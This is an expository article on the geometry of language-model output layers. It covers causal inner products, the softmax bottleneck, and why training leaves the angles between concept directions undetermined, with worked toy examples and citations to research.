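# Causal inner products and the geometry of unembedding space in language models

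## What are context vectors, unembedding vectors and concept directions?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It first condenses the text into a long list of numbers, called the context vector. It also has an unembedding vector of the same length for each word in its vocabulary, and it scores each word by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The direction from the unembedding vector for "king" to the one for "queen" is roughly the same as the direction from "man" to "woman". Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) gave this regularity a mathematical form in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They also proposed a causal inner product, which defines the angles between these concept directions so that concepts that can vary independently,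 such as a person's sex and the language of the text, are at right angles.

### Tokens, vectors and the softmax

The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are whole common words and fragments that make up rarer ones. Park and colleagues mainly test LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It has no single token for "princess", which it splits into "prin" and "cess", and its token for the French word "est" also appears in "estuary" and "estrange". Nearly all the examples in this literature are words that are single tokens.

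For a text x, the last layer of the network produces a context vector λ(x), which in LLaMA-2-7B is 4,096 numbers long. Park and colleagues call it the embedding, a name that other authors often give to the vectors at the input end of the network. On the output side, each token y has an unembedding vector γ(y) of the same length. Training settles the unembedding vectors once, whereas λ(x) is new for each text. The softmax formula turns the two into probabilities:

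$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}$$

or, in short, P(y|x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). The product λ·γ is the token's logit. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the scores add up to one.

A toy model has two dimensions instead of 4,096 and a vocabulary of three words. Its context vector for the text "The cat sat on the" is λ = (2, 1).

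| Word | γ | Logit λ·γ | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 | 20.09 | 0.721 |
| sofa | (1, 0) | 2·1 + 1·0 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.265 |
| moon | (−1, 1) | 2·(−1) + 1·1 = −1 | 0.37 | 0.013 |

The logit of "mat" is one higher than that of "sofa", so "mat" is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable. In general, the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, known as their log-odds, because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels in the ratio.

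### The linear algebra

The product in the table is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). For (1, 0) and (1, 1), the cosine is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1).

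The dot product is only one way to compare two vectors from the same space. Any symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive length defines an inner product, ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, with its own lengths and angles. The dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix. For example, the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) have dot product 4 − 1 = 3, but if M weights the second coordinate four times as heavily as the first, their inner product is 4 − 4 = 0, so they are orthogonal. The logit is a different kind of product. It pairs a vector from the context space with a vector from the word space, so it doesn't measure the angle between two words.

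Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The two coordinates of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have covariance zero, since knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other. With only the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the covariance is 1. For a vocabulary of unembedding vectors, the covariance matrix Cov(γ) has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere.

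A probe is a linear function that estimates the value of a concept from a vector. It is usually fitted by logistic regression, which finds a vector β and a number b such that β·λ + b is the log-odds that the concept is present. With β = (0, 2) and b = −1, the context vector (2, 1) gives log-odds of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. A steering vector is a vector added to a model's internal vector to change its output. Adding (0, −2) to the context vector of the cat example gives (2, −1). The logits of "mat", "sofa" and "moon" become 1, 2 and −3, and "sofa" becomes the most likely of the three, with probability 0.73.

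### From word analogies to concept directions

The idea that a concept might be a direction came from work on much smaller models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the word vectors that a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, had learned in its input layer. They found that each relation between words had its own vector offset. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was very close to the vector for "queen". Using the same arithmetic, they correctly answered almost 40% of a set of questions about grammatical forms and beat the best earlier systems on a test of semantic relations.

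The usual scoring overstates how well the offset method answers such questions, because it bars the three words of the question from being the answer. When Linzen (2016) lifted this ban in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the third word of the question in 93% of cases and the second word in another 5%. An example of the first error is answering "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" with "scream" instead of "screaming". With the ban in place, the offset method got about 60% right, while a baseline that ignored the offset and returned the nearest neighbour of the third word got about 24% overall and 70% on plurals. So some of the method's success comes from related words being close together, and some comes from the offset, which beat the baselines in every category, though sometimes narrowly.

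The choice of test matters as well. GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on BATS, a larger one, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out. (BATS is also where Park and colleagues found most of their word pairs.)

The offsets now have a reasonable explanation, at least in these simple models, which build their vectors from counts of how often words appear near each other. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not. They assume that each attribute multiplies a word's chance of appearing near any given neighbour by a factor that doesn't depend on the word's other attributes. For any given neighbour, the ratio between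 the chances for "king" and "queen" is then the same as the ratio for "man" and "woman". Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum, so in vectors built from those logarithms, the same change in one attribute always adds the same vector.

The independence assumption is strong, but the model agrees well with word statistics from Wikipedia, and the analogies hold under a fair amount of added noise. The model also explains the odd earlier finding that analogies persist even after researchers delete from the counts every pair that exemplifies the relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". In the model, the offset depends on the attribute's effect across the whole vocabulary, so removing a few entries barely changes it.

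The linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, is the idea that modern neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues reason about concepts that do have a direction, and their theorems cover only the vectors λ and γ at the end of the network.

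### A model with four words

Park and colleagues illustrate the independence of two concepts with "king", "queen" and their French counterparts "roi" and "reine". An idealised version needs just two vectors, u for the change from male to female (written male⇒female) and v for English⇒French.

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Male | king = (0, 0) | roi = v |
| Female | queen = u | reine = u + v |

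We can put "king" at the origin because shifting all the unembedding vectors by the same amount doesn't change the differences between logits. The vectors for the four words form a parallelogram, with "queen" minus "king" exactly equal to "reine" minus "roi". In a real model, the two differences are only approximately equal.

The probabilities depend only on λ·u and λ·v. Suppose these are −1 and −3 for the text "Long live the". The logits of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are then 0, −1, −3 and −4, and their probabilities are about 70%, 26%, 3% and 1%. The log-odds of the female word over the male word are −1 in both languages.

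### Three readings of "linear"

When people say that a model represents a concept linearly, Park and colleagues observe, they may mean any of three things.

One interpretation is that the differences between paired words all lie along a single line, which is their common subspace. The analogy literature uses this interpretation, which involves only word vectors. In the four-word model, it holds because both male-female differences equal u.

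Another is linear measurement, in which a concept counts as linear if a probe can read it off, for instance if the log-odds that the next word will be French are a linear function of the context vector. How well this works depends a good deal on how one defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Probes on its internal vectors were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's.

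The last is linear intervention, in which adding a suitable steering vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts unchanged. In the best-known demonstration, researchers found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model's answers towards the bridge by amplifying it. Changing the output in this way is easier than leaving everything else unchanged. A vector that turns "king" into "queen" but also makes French more likely would not meet the definition.

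### Two puzzles

The first puzzle is how the three readings relate. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on the same work, Veitch (2023) stressed that there is no obvious reason for them to be related at all. A researcher could find a very consistent offset between word vectors and still not know whether it would work as a probe or as a steering vector.

Probes pick up whatever correlates with the concept in the data. If the French texts in a sample are mostly about men, a probe for French will partly be a probe for maleness. A good probe is also not necessarily a good steering vector. People commonly steer by adding the probe's vector β directly to the context vector. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this a type mismatch, because β is a rule for reading context vectors and is not guaranteed to make sense as a displacement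 of them.

The four-word model shows how adding a vector to change one concept can also change another. Let u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and let λ = (−1, −2), which gives the products λ·u = −1 and λ·v = −3 from before. The vector u is a perfect probe here, since λ·u is exactly the log-odds of "queen" over "king". Adding u to λ gives the new context vector (0, −2), which makes "queen" and "king" equally likely, as intended. But it also raises λ·v from −3 to −2, which unintentionally increases the combined probability of the two French words from about 5% to 12%.

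The second puzzle is which inner product makes the angles between concept directions meaningful. Researchers use the cosine between two directions to measure how related the concepts are. They also project a vector onto a direction, keeping only the part that lies along it, to isolate or remove a concept. Both operations need an inner product, and researchers usually choose the dot product, mostly because it is the default. In the example, the dot product puts male⇒female and English⇒French at 45 degrees, with a cosine of 0.71, which would suggest that femaleness and French are related concepts. A different matrix M would put the same two directions at 90 degrees without changing the probabilities the model assigns to the four words.

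## What does the softmax output layer force to be linear?

Some of the linear structure in a language model follows from the softmax formula alone. The log-odds of any two tokens a and b are the difference between their logits, which can be written as a single product:

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(a)-\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(b) = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(a)-\gamma(b)\big)$$

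The right-hand side is linear in the context vector, with the difference between the two unembedding vectors as its coefficients. In the toy model, "mat" minus "sofa" is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), so for every text the log-odds of "mat" over "sofa" equal the second coordinate of the context vector.

This holds in any model that applies a softmax to such dot products. As Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) show in *All or None*, that includes decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current large language models. It also includes a network with random weights that has never processed a sentence. (Google's Gemma 2 models squash their scores with a tanh function before the softmax, so for them the identity applies to the scores before squashing.)

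We may therefore learn very little from a perfectly accurate linear probe. LLaMA-2-7B's 32,000 tokens form about 512 million pairs, and each pair has a direction that gives its log-odds exactly, whether the tokens are related, like "queen" and "king", or unrelated, like "queen" and "table".

The guarantee also covers only single pairs of tokens. The log-odds that the next word is French rather than English compare two sums of probabilities, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is generally not linear. In the four-word model it happens to be:

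$$\frac{P(\text{roi})+P(\text{reine})}{P(\text{king})+P(\text{queen})}=\frac{e^{\lambda\cdot v}\,(1+e^{\lambda\cdot u})}{1+e^{\lambda\cdot u}}=e^{\lambda\cdot v}$$

The bracket cancels only because "reine" minus "queen" is the same vector as "roi" minus "king". Training has to produce this equality, since the softmax doesn't force it. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B and found a common direction for 26 of them, all except thing⇒part, the relation between an object and one of its parts. They also need shared directions to extend the identity from token pairs to concepts.

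Shared directions limit the next-word distributions a model can produce. If "queen" minus "king" equals "woman" minus "man" in unembedding space, the two pairs have the same log-odds in every context, so P(queen)·P(man) = P(king)·P(woman). Suppose a story has two characters, a king and a woman, and the next sentence begins "The first to speak was the". A good prediction might give "king" and "woman" 45% each and "queen" and "man" 5% each. No context vector can produce these probabilities, because the left side of the equation would be 0.0025 and the right side 0.2025. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses this parallelogram as a simple example of how the output layer rules out some distributions. Real parallelograms are only approximate, which leaves a model some room to get around the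 problem, though it may need a context vector with a very large norm.

### The rank of the logit matrix

The same kind of restriction applies to the whole vocabulary. If the rows of a matrix H are the context vectors of N texts, and the rows of a matrix W are the V unembedding vectors, then the table of all logits is L = HWᵀ, with one row per text and one column per token.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all its rows by scaling and adding. Let w₁ be the list of the first coordinates of all V unembedding vectors, w₂ the list of their second coordinates, and so on up to w_d, where d is the length of the vectors. The row of L for a text with context vector λ is

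$$\lambda_1 w_1+\lambda_2 w_2+\dots+\lambda_d w_d$$

Every row is a weighted sum of the same d lists, so the rank of L is at most d, however many texts there are. Subtracting the logarithm of each text's softmax denominator from every entry in its row gives the log-probabilities. This adds a multiple of the all-ones list to each row, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the context vector has d = 4,096 dimensions. A distribution over 32,000 tokens has 31,999 free numbers, since the probabilities must add up to one, and the context vector can control at most 4,096 of them, or about 13%. Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304 dimensions for 256,000 tokens, or 0.9%, not counting the effect of squashing the logits. Marconato and colleagues call the number of dimensions that affect the probabilities a model's effective complexity. It can be smaller than d but never larger.

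A model with d = 1 illustrates the problem. Let the unembeddings of "cold", "mild" and "hot" be −1, 0 and 1. Their logits are −λ, 0 and λ, which implies P(mild)² = P(cold)·P(hot). No λ gives "cold" and "hot" 45% each and "mild" 10%, because 0.01 isn't 0.2025. "Mild" can't even be the single most likely word, because all three words tie at λ = 0 and any other λ makes "cold" or "hot" the most likely. Moving "cold" and "hot" both to 1 and leaving "mild" at 0 allows the 45–10–45 split, but then the model can't make "hot" more likely than "cold" after any text, even one about the Sahara.

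### The softmax bottleneck and mixtures of softmaxes

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) named this limit the softmax bottleneck. If the true log-probabilities of a language form a matrix of rank above d + 1, no network can match them with context vectors of length d, however powerful its earlier layers are. Yang and colleagues conjectured that the true rank is far higher than the few hundred dimensions then in use, because predictions depend so finely on context. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on US history. They couldn't prove the conjecture because the true distribution is unknown.

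Their remedy was a mixture of softmaxes. The model computes several context vectors for the same text, turns each into a probability distribution, and takes a weighted average of the distributions. The logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms, so the rank bound no longer applies. Averaging the context vectors before the softmax wouldn't help, because the result is another context vector.

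They tested this with recurrent networks on Penn Treebank, which has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The ordinary model's log-probabilities had rank 400, equal to its d. With a mixture of 15 softmaxes and a d of 280, the rank was 9,981. Test perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, fell from 58.95 to 55.97. On a billion-word corpus, it fell from 42.77 to 37.10 with slightly fewer parameters. The mixture didn't improve models that predict single characters, where the rank limit doesn't constrain the model. This is good evidence that the limit contributed to the difference in the word-level results.

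Rank alone does not explain perplexity, though. A mixture of three softmaxes had rank 6,467, about 16 times that of the ordinary model, but its perplexity of 58.62 was barely better. The larger mixtures also made training two to three times slower, and language models have generally kept the single linear output layer.

### How much the limit matters in practice

Two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability. If all the tokens lie at different points on a circle and the context vector points at one of them, that token has the highest logit, and lengthening the context vector raises its probability from 1/V to as close to 1 as one likes. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that any model with d ≥ 2 can match the top token's probability to any precision. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*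 (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) derives bounds for the top m tokens together and finds that even a random output matrix can get them right for fairly large m. So the bottleneck mostly constrains unlikely tokens, except where likely tokens have special arrangements such as the parallelogram.

The softmax output layer may still limit small models. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models with many saved training checkpoints. In models of up to 410 million parameters, the error on familiar kinds of text started rising again late in training. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% to 73.4%. In the smallest models, the context vectors became concentrated in a narrow range of directions at about the same time.

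That is only a correlation. In a more telling experiment, several trained models were frozen and new output layers of limited rank were fitted to their context vectors. Predictions got noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. LLaMA-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B both have hidden dimensions well above 1,000.

Godey and colleagues also tried to estimate how many dimensions are needed to represent language, using tables of the probability of each token following a given sequence of four tokens. An approximation with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but it became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000. These figures are hard to compare with d, because the tables contained probabilities and the softmax bound applies to their logarithms.

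### Low rank over whole sequences

The rank bound applies to a single next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, asked whether something similar holds for longer continuations. They took up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations from a collection of texts and combined every opening with every continuation. They then built a matrix with a row for each opening and columns containing the logits of the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation.

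The softmax doesn't force this matrix to have low rank. The columns for any one continuation have rank at most d, but different continuations could follow entirely different patterns. In trained models, they largely share the same patterns. The matrix's singular values measure the sizes of its independent components. In the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-7b, the i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α ≈ 0.536. When α is above 0.5, some fixed rank achieves a given accuracy however large the matrix grows, but with α this close to 0.5, that rank may be very high. An untrained OLMo-1b had α ≈ 0.374, and the low-rank structure appeared early in its training.

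Golowich and colleagues then used the structure to generate text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of scrambled, nonsensical prompts, and chose each new token from the same weighted sum of the model's logits for those prompts. The resulting distributions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint were. Finding the weights required running the model on the target prompt with many continuations, so the method can't yet be used to answer a prompt that the model has never received. But it shows that linear relations between texts carry over to continuations that weren't used to fit them. The model learned this regularity, as it learned shared concept directions.

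### The output layer as a bottleneck for training

In 2026 the debate shifted from what a model can express to what it can learn. For each text, training corrects the logits with a gradient, a list of V numbers that each give a token's predicted probability minus its actual frequency. The output layer compresses this list into d numbers before passing it back to the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi found that the part lost in this compression made up 95–99% of the gradient's norm in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3.

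To see whether this slows learning, they trained eight models of about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens, varying only the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens to reach the lowest-rank model's final loss, a 16-fold speedup. They also trained models on SpamLang, an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. With d = 576, the models increasingly failed as the vocabulary grew to 131,072 symbols, even though two dimensions are enough to represent the language.

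Murugan (2026) objects in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* that a low-rank output layer changes the model's predictions as well as its gradients. Murugan separated the two effects in a small model with d = 96 and 8,192 tokens. Halving only the rank of the gradient passed back to the network raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the output layer itself raised it by 0.180. The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the network is still useful because it adjusts the unembedding vectors. When Murugan removed that part from the unembedding update in an even smaller model, the loss rose by 0.625.

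The SpamLang result also has a simpler explanation. A text that repeats one symbol 64 times counts as only one independent example, so at the largest vocabulary the models saw about five independent examples of each symbol, not the roughly 300 that Godey and Artzi counted.

These criticisms of the causal claim are fair, but Murugan's largest model had only 2.26 million parameters. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) provides newer evidence from larger models. It adds a second output layer that can copy a token from earlier in the text, and this layer's gradient bypasses the compression over the vocabulary. With this layer, models with 1.7 billion parameters reached the same loss 1.25 to 2 times faster. The gain mostly disappeared when Godey and Artzi blocked the new layer's gradient from reaching the rest of the network. There was also no gain in models that read single bytes,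 whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than d.

Both controls fit the bottleneck explanation, but the first doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because blocking the gradient also stops the network from learning to form context vectors that are useful for copying. Compression certainly occurs, but whether and how much it harms large models is still an open question.

### More concepts than dimensions

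The number of dimensions also limits how many concept directions can be orthogonal. Suppose that v₁, …, v_k are nonzero vectors, orthogonal to each other under some inner product ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, and that a weighted sum of them is zero:

$$c_1v_1+c_2v_2+\dots+c_kv_k=0$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with v₁ removes every term but the first and leaves c₁⟨v₁, v₁⟩ = 0. Since ⟨v₁, v₁⟩ is positive, c₁ must be zero, and the same argument works for the other weights. So none of the vectors is a linear combination of the others, and a space of d dimensions can contain at most d such vectors. This limit holds for every M, so at most 4,096 concept directions in LLaMA-2-7B can be exactly orthogonal to each other, and at most 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B.

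A causal inner product requires two concepts' directions to be orthogonal only if the concepts are causally separable, meaning they can vary independently of each other. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, so their directions may lie at any angle. The limit therefore applies only to sets of concepts that are all separable from one another. Park and colleagues assume d such concepts, the maximum, when they derive a formula for their inner product. If one more concept were separable from all of these and had its own direction, no causal inner product could exist. However, a space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more than d vectors that are only approximately orthogonal.

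The conflict is in the model's probabilities, so no choice of M can remove it. In the two-dimensional four-word model, the directions u for male⇒female and v for English⇒French span the plane. If we add capitalisation as a third concept, its direction must be a combination of the two, say u + v. The log-odds of "King" over "king" then always equal the log-odds of "queen" over "king" plus those of "roi" over "king". Any change to the context vector that raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of "roi" over "king" will therefore also raise those of "King" over "king".

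## Why does training leave angles and lengths undetermined?

Training adjusts a language model to raise the probability of the words that actually come next in its training texts. The vectors λ and γ affect this objective only through the probabilities, so any two sets of vectors with the same probabilities are equally good solutions. As Park and colleagues point out, there are always infinitely many such sets. Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β, and replace every unembedding vector γ by Aγ + β and every context vector λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The logit becomes

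$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top(A\gamma+\beta)=\lambda^\top A^{-1}A\gamma+\lambda^\top A^{-1}\beta=\lambda\cdot\gamma+\lambda^\top A^{-1}\beta$$

The term λᵀA⁻¹β doesn't contain γ, so it adds the same amount to every token's logit. It therefore cancels in the softmax, and the model's probabilities stay the same for any text.

For an example, take the four-word model with "king" at the origin, u = (1, 0) for male⇒female and v = (0, 1) for English⇒French. The two directions are at right angles. With the context vector λ = (2, 1), the products are λ·u = 2 and λ·v = 1. Now let

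$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Then u stays at (1, 0), v moves to (1, 1) and λ moves to (2, −1). The new products are 2·1 + (−1)·0 = 2 and 2·1 + (−1)·1 = 1, the same as before, but the cosine of u and v rises from 0 to 0.71. These are the u and v that made femaleness and French look like related concepts in the earlier example. A different choice of A could put them at any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

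The dot product of the moved vectors is (Au)ᵀ(Av) = uᵀ(AᵀA)v. Moving the vectors by A therefore has the same effect on angles as leaving them in place and switching to the inner product with matrix M = AᵀA. Every inner product comes from some A in this way. In LLaMA-2-7B, M has about 8.4 million free entries, and the training objective doesn't determine any of them.

### What changes and what stays the same

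The same A changes some properties of the four-word model and preserves others:

| Property | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "queen" over "king" (λ·u) | 2 | 2 |
| Log-odds of "roi" over "king" (λ·v) | 1 | 1 |
| "reine" − "roi" equals "queen" − "king" | yes | yes |
| Dimension of the space that u and v span | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine of u and v | 0 | 0.71 |
| Length of v | 1 | 1.41 |
| Which French word is closer to "queen" | reine | roi |
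| Share of variance along the top principal component | 50% | 87% |

The transformation A keeps parallel lines parallel and preserves the dimension of a subspace. If one vector is twice as long as another in the same direction, it stays twice as long. A linear probe for context vectors still works if its coefficients are changed to match. But A can change cosines, lengths and nearest neighbours. It can also change the principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, because the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ.

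The shift β does not change the differences between word vectors, but it can change the cosines between the vectors themselves. For instance, "queen" at (1, 0) and "roi" at (0, 1) have cosine 0. Adding (10, 10) to every word vector raises their cosine to 0.995.

This problem is older than large language models. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) pointed out that the training objective allows any invertible map of the word vectors, but the usual tests use cosines, which only rotations and uniform rescaling are sure to preserve. Two solutions that fit the training objective equally well can therefore get different test scores.

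### Is anything else undetermined?

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under certain conditions, an invertible linear map is the only difference there can be between the context vectors of two models with the same outputs. The proof is short. Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to every token after every text, and both have vectors of length d. Pick d pairs of tokens, and make the differences between their unembedding vectors the columns of a matrix L for one model and L′ for the other. Equal probabilities imply equal log-odds, so for every text

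$$L'^\top\lambda'(x)=L^\top\lambda(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda'(x)=(L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top\lambda(x)$$

The matrix on the right doesn't depend on the text, so a single linear map turns all the context vectors of one model into those of the other. A similar argument applies to the unembedding vectors.

The step from the left equation to the right one requires L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This condition needs at least d + 1 tokens whose unembedding vectors don't all lie in a flat subspace of fewer than d dimensions. LLaMA-2-7B needs 4,097 such tokens and has a vocabulary of 32,000. The invariance under A holds without this condition, so the outputs certainly leave angles undetermined. The claim that they leave nothing further undetermined depends on the theorem's assumptions.

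Marconato and colleagues drop the diversity condition and the requirement that both models' vectors have the same number of dimensions. Suppose that d = 3 but all the differences between unembedding vectors lie in a plane. The part of the context vector perpendicular to the plane then never affects a probability. It could be zero in one model and equal the square of the text's length in another, otherwise identical model. The two models would have the same outputs, but no invertible linear map would connect them. Marconato and colleagues proved that two models have the same outputs exactly when invertible linear maps connect the parts of their vectors that affect the probabilities.

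They use this to determine which linear properties follow from the outputs. One such property involves questions added to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the question linearly if one fixed matrix and one fixed shift turn any text's context vector into the context vector of the text plus the question, as far as the relevant answers are concerned. If this property depends only on the parts of the vectors that affect the probabilities, it holds either in all models with the same outputs or in none. The same is then true of the linear probe that reads the answer from the text's own context vector.

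Parallel differences between words are only guaranteed to carry over within the part of the representation that affects the model's predictions. Yet researchers often see them in plots of the top principal components, which the irrelevant parts would dominate if they were large. Marconato and colleagues infer that the irrelevant parts must be small in such models. Either the diversity condition happens to hold, or something about the architecture or the training algorithm makes small irrelevant parts more likely.

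### Models with nearly the same outputs

In practice, no two separately trained models have identical outputs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained from different random starting points. The predictions became more similar early in training, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was lower for infrequent tokens and for content words, which include "king" and "queen".

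The theorems' conclusion can fail when two models' outputs are only nearly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' context vectors can be far from linearly related even when their outputs are arbitrarily similar. They measured the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure in language modelling, which gives little weight to unlikely tokens. The two models they constructed agree on the most likely token but rank the others differently. Making the unembedding vectors longer drives the probabilities of those other tokens towards zero, so their ranking barely affects the divergence. As the length grew from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of context vectors, which would be 1 if they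 were linearly related, stayed at about 0.001.

Something similar happened in image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on ten kinds of object. Two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other, and the correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the construction because the two classifiers' outputs weren't very close (their divergence was about 1.1) and the classifiers had only two dimensions.

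Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between outputs, which gives weight to the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens, and prove that models whose outputs are close by this measure do have similar vectors. However, their bound is informative only for distances below 1/(2d), which would be about 0.0001 for LLaMA-2-7B. They also found that wider networks learned more similar vectors in small synthetic tasks. Roeder and colleagues had found the same trend with larger networks and more data. In four sizes of GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, they found that the last layers were much closer to being linearly related than earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, although strictly the theorem doesn't apply to models of different widths.

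### Stating which changes a claim survives

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about a model's representations is incomplete unless it specifies the transformations under which it should hold. "These two differences are parallel" holds under every invertible linear map. "These two directions are orthogonal" holds under rotations and uniform rescaling, and "this vector has length 5" holds only under rotations and reflections. Adding a fixed shift to all the vectors affects none of these claims. A claim that holds under more transformations is more informative about the model itself, rather than the coordinates used to describe it.

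In their scheme, a full statement also names the mathematical object and the procedure that produced it, because two lists of 4,096 numbers can be different kinds of object. If a change of coordinates multiplies a set of vectors by a matrix B, a displacement s between two of them becomes Bs, but a probe w must become B⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. For context vectors, B is A⁻ᵀ, so a steering vector is multiplied by A⁻ᵀ and a probe by A.

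In the four-word model with u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the vector (1, 0) works as both a probe and a steering vector for sex. After the change of coordinates, the probe is still (1, 0), but the steering vector is (1, −1). Steering with the probe would also make the text more French, as in the earlier example.

Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into displacements that works in all coordinate systems is the useless one that turns every probe into zero. An inner product also turns probes into displacements, but the result is independent of the coordinates only if the inner product changes along with the vectors, as Park and colleagues' causal inner product is meant to do.

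Yao and colleagues find unstated assumptions of this kind in several published analyses. One is SVCCA, the measure behind the GPT-2 comparison. Invertible linear maps don't change the result of its final step, but it first discards all but the top principal components, which depend on the coordinates. Another is KeyDiff, which saves memory by deleting stored "key" vectors, which the model's attention layers use to look up earlier tokens. KeyDiff uses the keys' cosines to choose which to delete. Attention scores are products of keys with "query" vectors, so the keys have a freedom much like that of γ. KeyDiff can therefore delete different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues object to using these cosines to explain what the model computes, not to KeyDiff's performance.

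### Does training pick a geometry anyway?

Training still produces one particular set of vectors, with definite angles between them, and the training process may make some geometries more likely than others even though the objective does not distinguish between them.

Weight decay is one possible source of such a preference, because it penalizes the squared size of the weights, which does depend on A. If the squared lengths of all the unembedding vectors add up to 16 and those of the context vectors add up to 1, halving the unembedding vectors and doubling the context vectors leaves every logit unchanged but reduces the total from 17 to 8. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that the form of the penalty matters in linear models with one set of vectors for users and another for items. Penalizing the product of the two matrices leaves the cosines dependent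 on an arbitrary rescaling, while penalizing each matrix separately removes the freedom to rescale.

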